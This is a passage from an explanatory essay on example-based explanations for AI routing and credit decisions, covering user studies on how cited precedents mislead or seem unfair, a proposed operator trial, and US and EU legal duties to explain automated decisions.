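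The studies disagree less than they seem to. Examples helped when readers could see that the cases didn't fit, as when the simulated AI confused churros with sweet potato fries, or when the cases came with a record of failure. They did harm when convincing cases accompanied a wrong answer. A search for similar cases tends by design to return convincing ones, so an operator who sees only successful precedents is more at risk of being misled.

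### Testing an explanation of a routing decision

None of these studies tested an explanation of a routing decision, so applying their findings to routers involves some guesswork. People can compare two photographs at a glance, but comparing two support tickets takes reading and some knowledge of the system. Operators may check cited cases less often than these participants did, or they may know their own agents well enough to do better.

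A company could run its own trial with past tasks whose best assignment is known, including a fair number that the router got wrong. It could assign operators at random to see one of four versions:

- the assignment alone;
- the assignment with the cases the router now cites;
- the assignment with the nearest cases for every agent, including failures;
- the assignment with randomly chosen successes of the selected agent.

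The main result would be how often each group accepts right assignments and how often it accepts wrong ones. An explanation that raises both rates equally makes people more likely to agree but no better at telling right assignments from wrong ones. If randomly chosen past successes persuade operators as well as the cited cases do, operators are responding to the presence of a precedent rather than its content.

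The trial should also ask operators to name one change that would have sent the task to another agent, then make it and rerun the router. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface that shows an input, such as a heart recording, alongside its nearest neighbours and lets the user edit the input to see how the output changes. An operator could use a similar tool to delete the word "login" from a complaint and find out whether the cited cases had anything to do with the assignment.

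### When the decision is about the reader

An operator who reads a routing explanation is checking someone else's work, whereas people who have lost something because of a decision tend to be harder on reasons drawn from other people's cases. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) presented invented decisions about loans, promotions, insurance and frozen bank accounts, all unfavourable to the person concerned. In one, a driver called Sarah does not get the cheapest insurance rate. The insurer tells her that it relied on thousands of past cases and gives the example of Claire, a driver of similar age and habits who had an accident the following year.

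They compared this style with three others: a list of how much each factor counted, statistics for people of the same age or gender, and a statement of what would have changed the decision. In one online study, 325 people each saw a single style or no explanation, and the style mostly made no significant difference to how fair they found the decisions. In another, 65 people saw all four styles for the same decision. They judged the process less fair and the factors less appropriate when the explanation cited a similar case, most consistently when compared with the statement of what would have changed the decision.

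In 19 interviews, people gave reasons that went beyond personal taste. One pointed out that a past employee's poor performance didn't mean the new candidate would perform badly, because other factors might have affected that employee. Another wanted to know how many previous customers the company had used. Several valued explanations that told the person what to do differently, which Sarah can't learn from Claire's accident.

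The preference studies addressed a different question. Jeyakumar's participants compared ways to explain what a network had recognised, and nothing happened to them if it was wrong. A similar picture is quick to check in that situation. Someone refused a loan wants to know whether the lender considered their own circumstances, and citing a stranger's default can make it look as if they were judged on someone else's record. The studies of meals and of fairness both found that people's opinions depended on what they were doing with the explanation or what they could compare it with, so we can't say in general that people like examples or that they find them unfair.

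Participants in the fairness study judged fictional people, and Binns and colleagues wrote the explanations instead of taking them from a working model. They chose not to study whether the explanations were faithful. A lender could raise its fairness ratings by switching to a statement of what would have changed the decision, even if that statement were false.

### What the law asks for

Most routing decisions, such as assigning a login complaint to agent B, create no legal duty to explain. A duty may arise when a router helps decide something important about a person, for example by sending a loan application to a model that can refuse it.

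In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require lenders to state their real reasons for refusing credit, a duty that Shanklin and colleagues used as their case study. The reasons must be specific, so lenders can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. An explanation such as "Your application resembled those of borrowers who defaulted" has much the same fault, because it names no factor that the applicant could check or correct.

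A lender that actually decided by comparing applicants with past borrowers would also have to name what counted against this applicant, such as a short credit history. That is feasible if the comparison uses named factors, but much harder if the similarity score comes from embeddings, whose coordinates have no names.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk.

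The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result.

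On that reading, a list of similar cases would not be enough by itself in Europe either, but it could be part of an adequate answer if the cases decided the outcome. A company could say which of the applicant's details it compared, how it selected the closest past customers, how many of them had failed to pay, and which change in the details would have reversed the decision. Citing the cases is also difficult because they contain other people's data. The court said that a company that wants to withhold information to protect other people's data or a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

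If a company's stated reason for a decision were a case that a program looked up afterward, that reason would fail under both laws, because the case was neither a factor the lender considered nor part of the procedure that produced the result.
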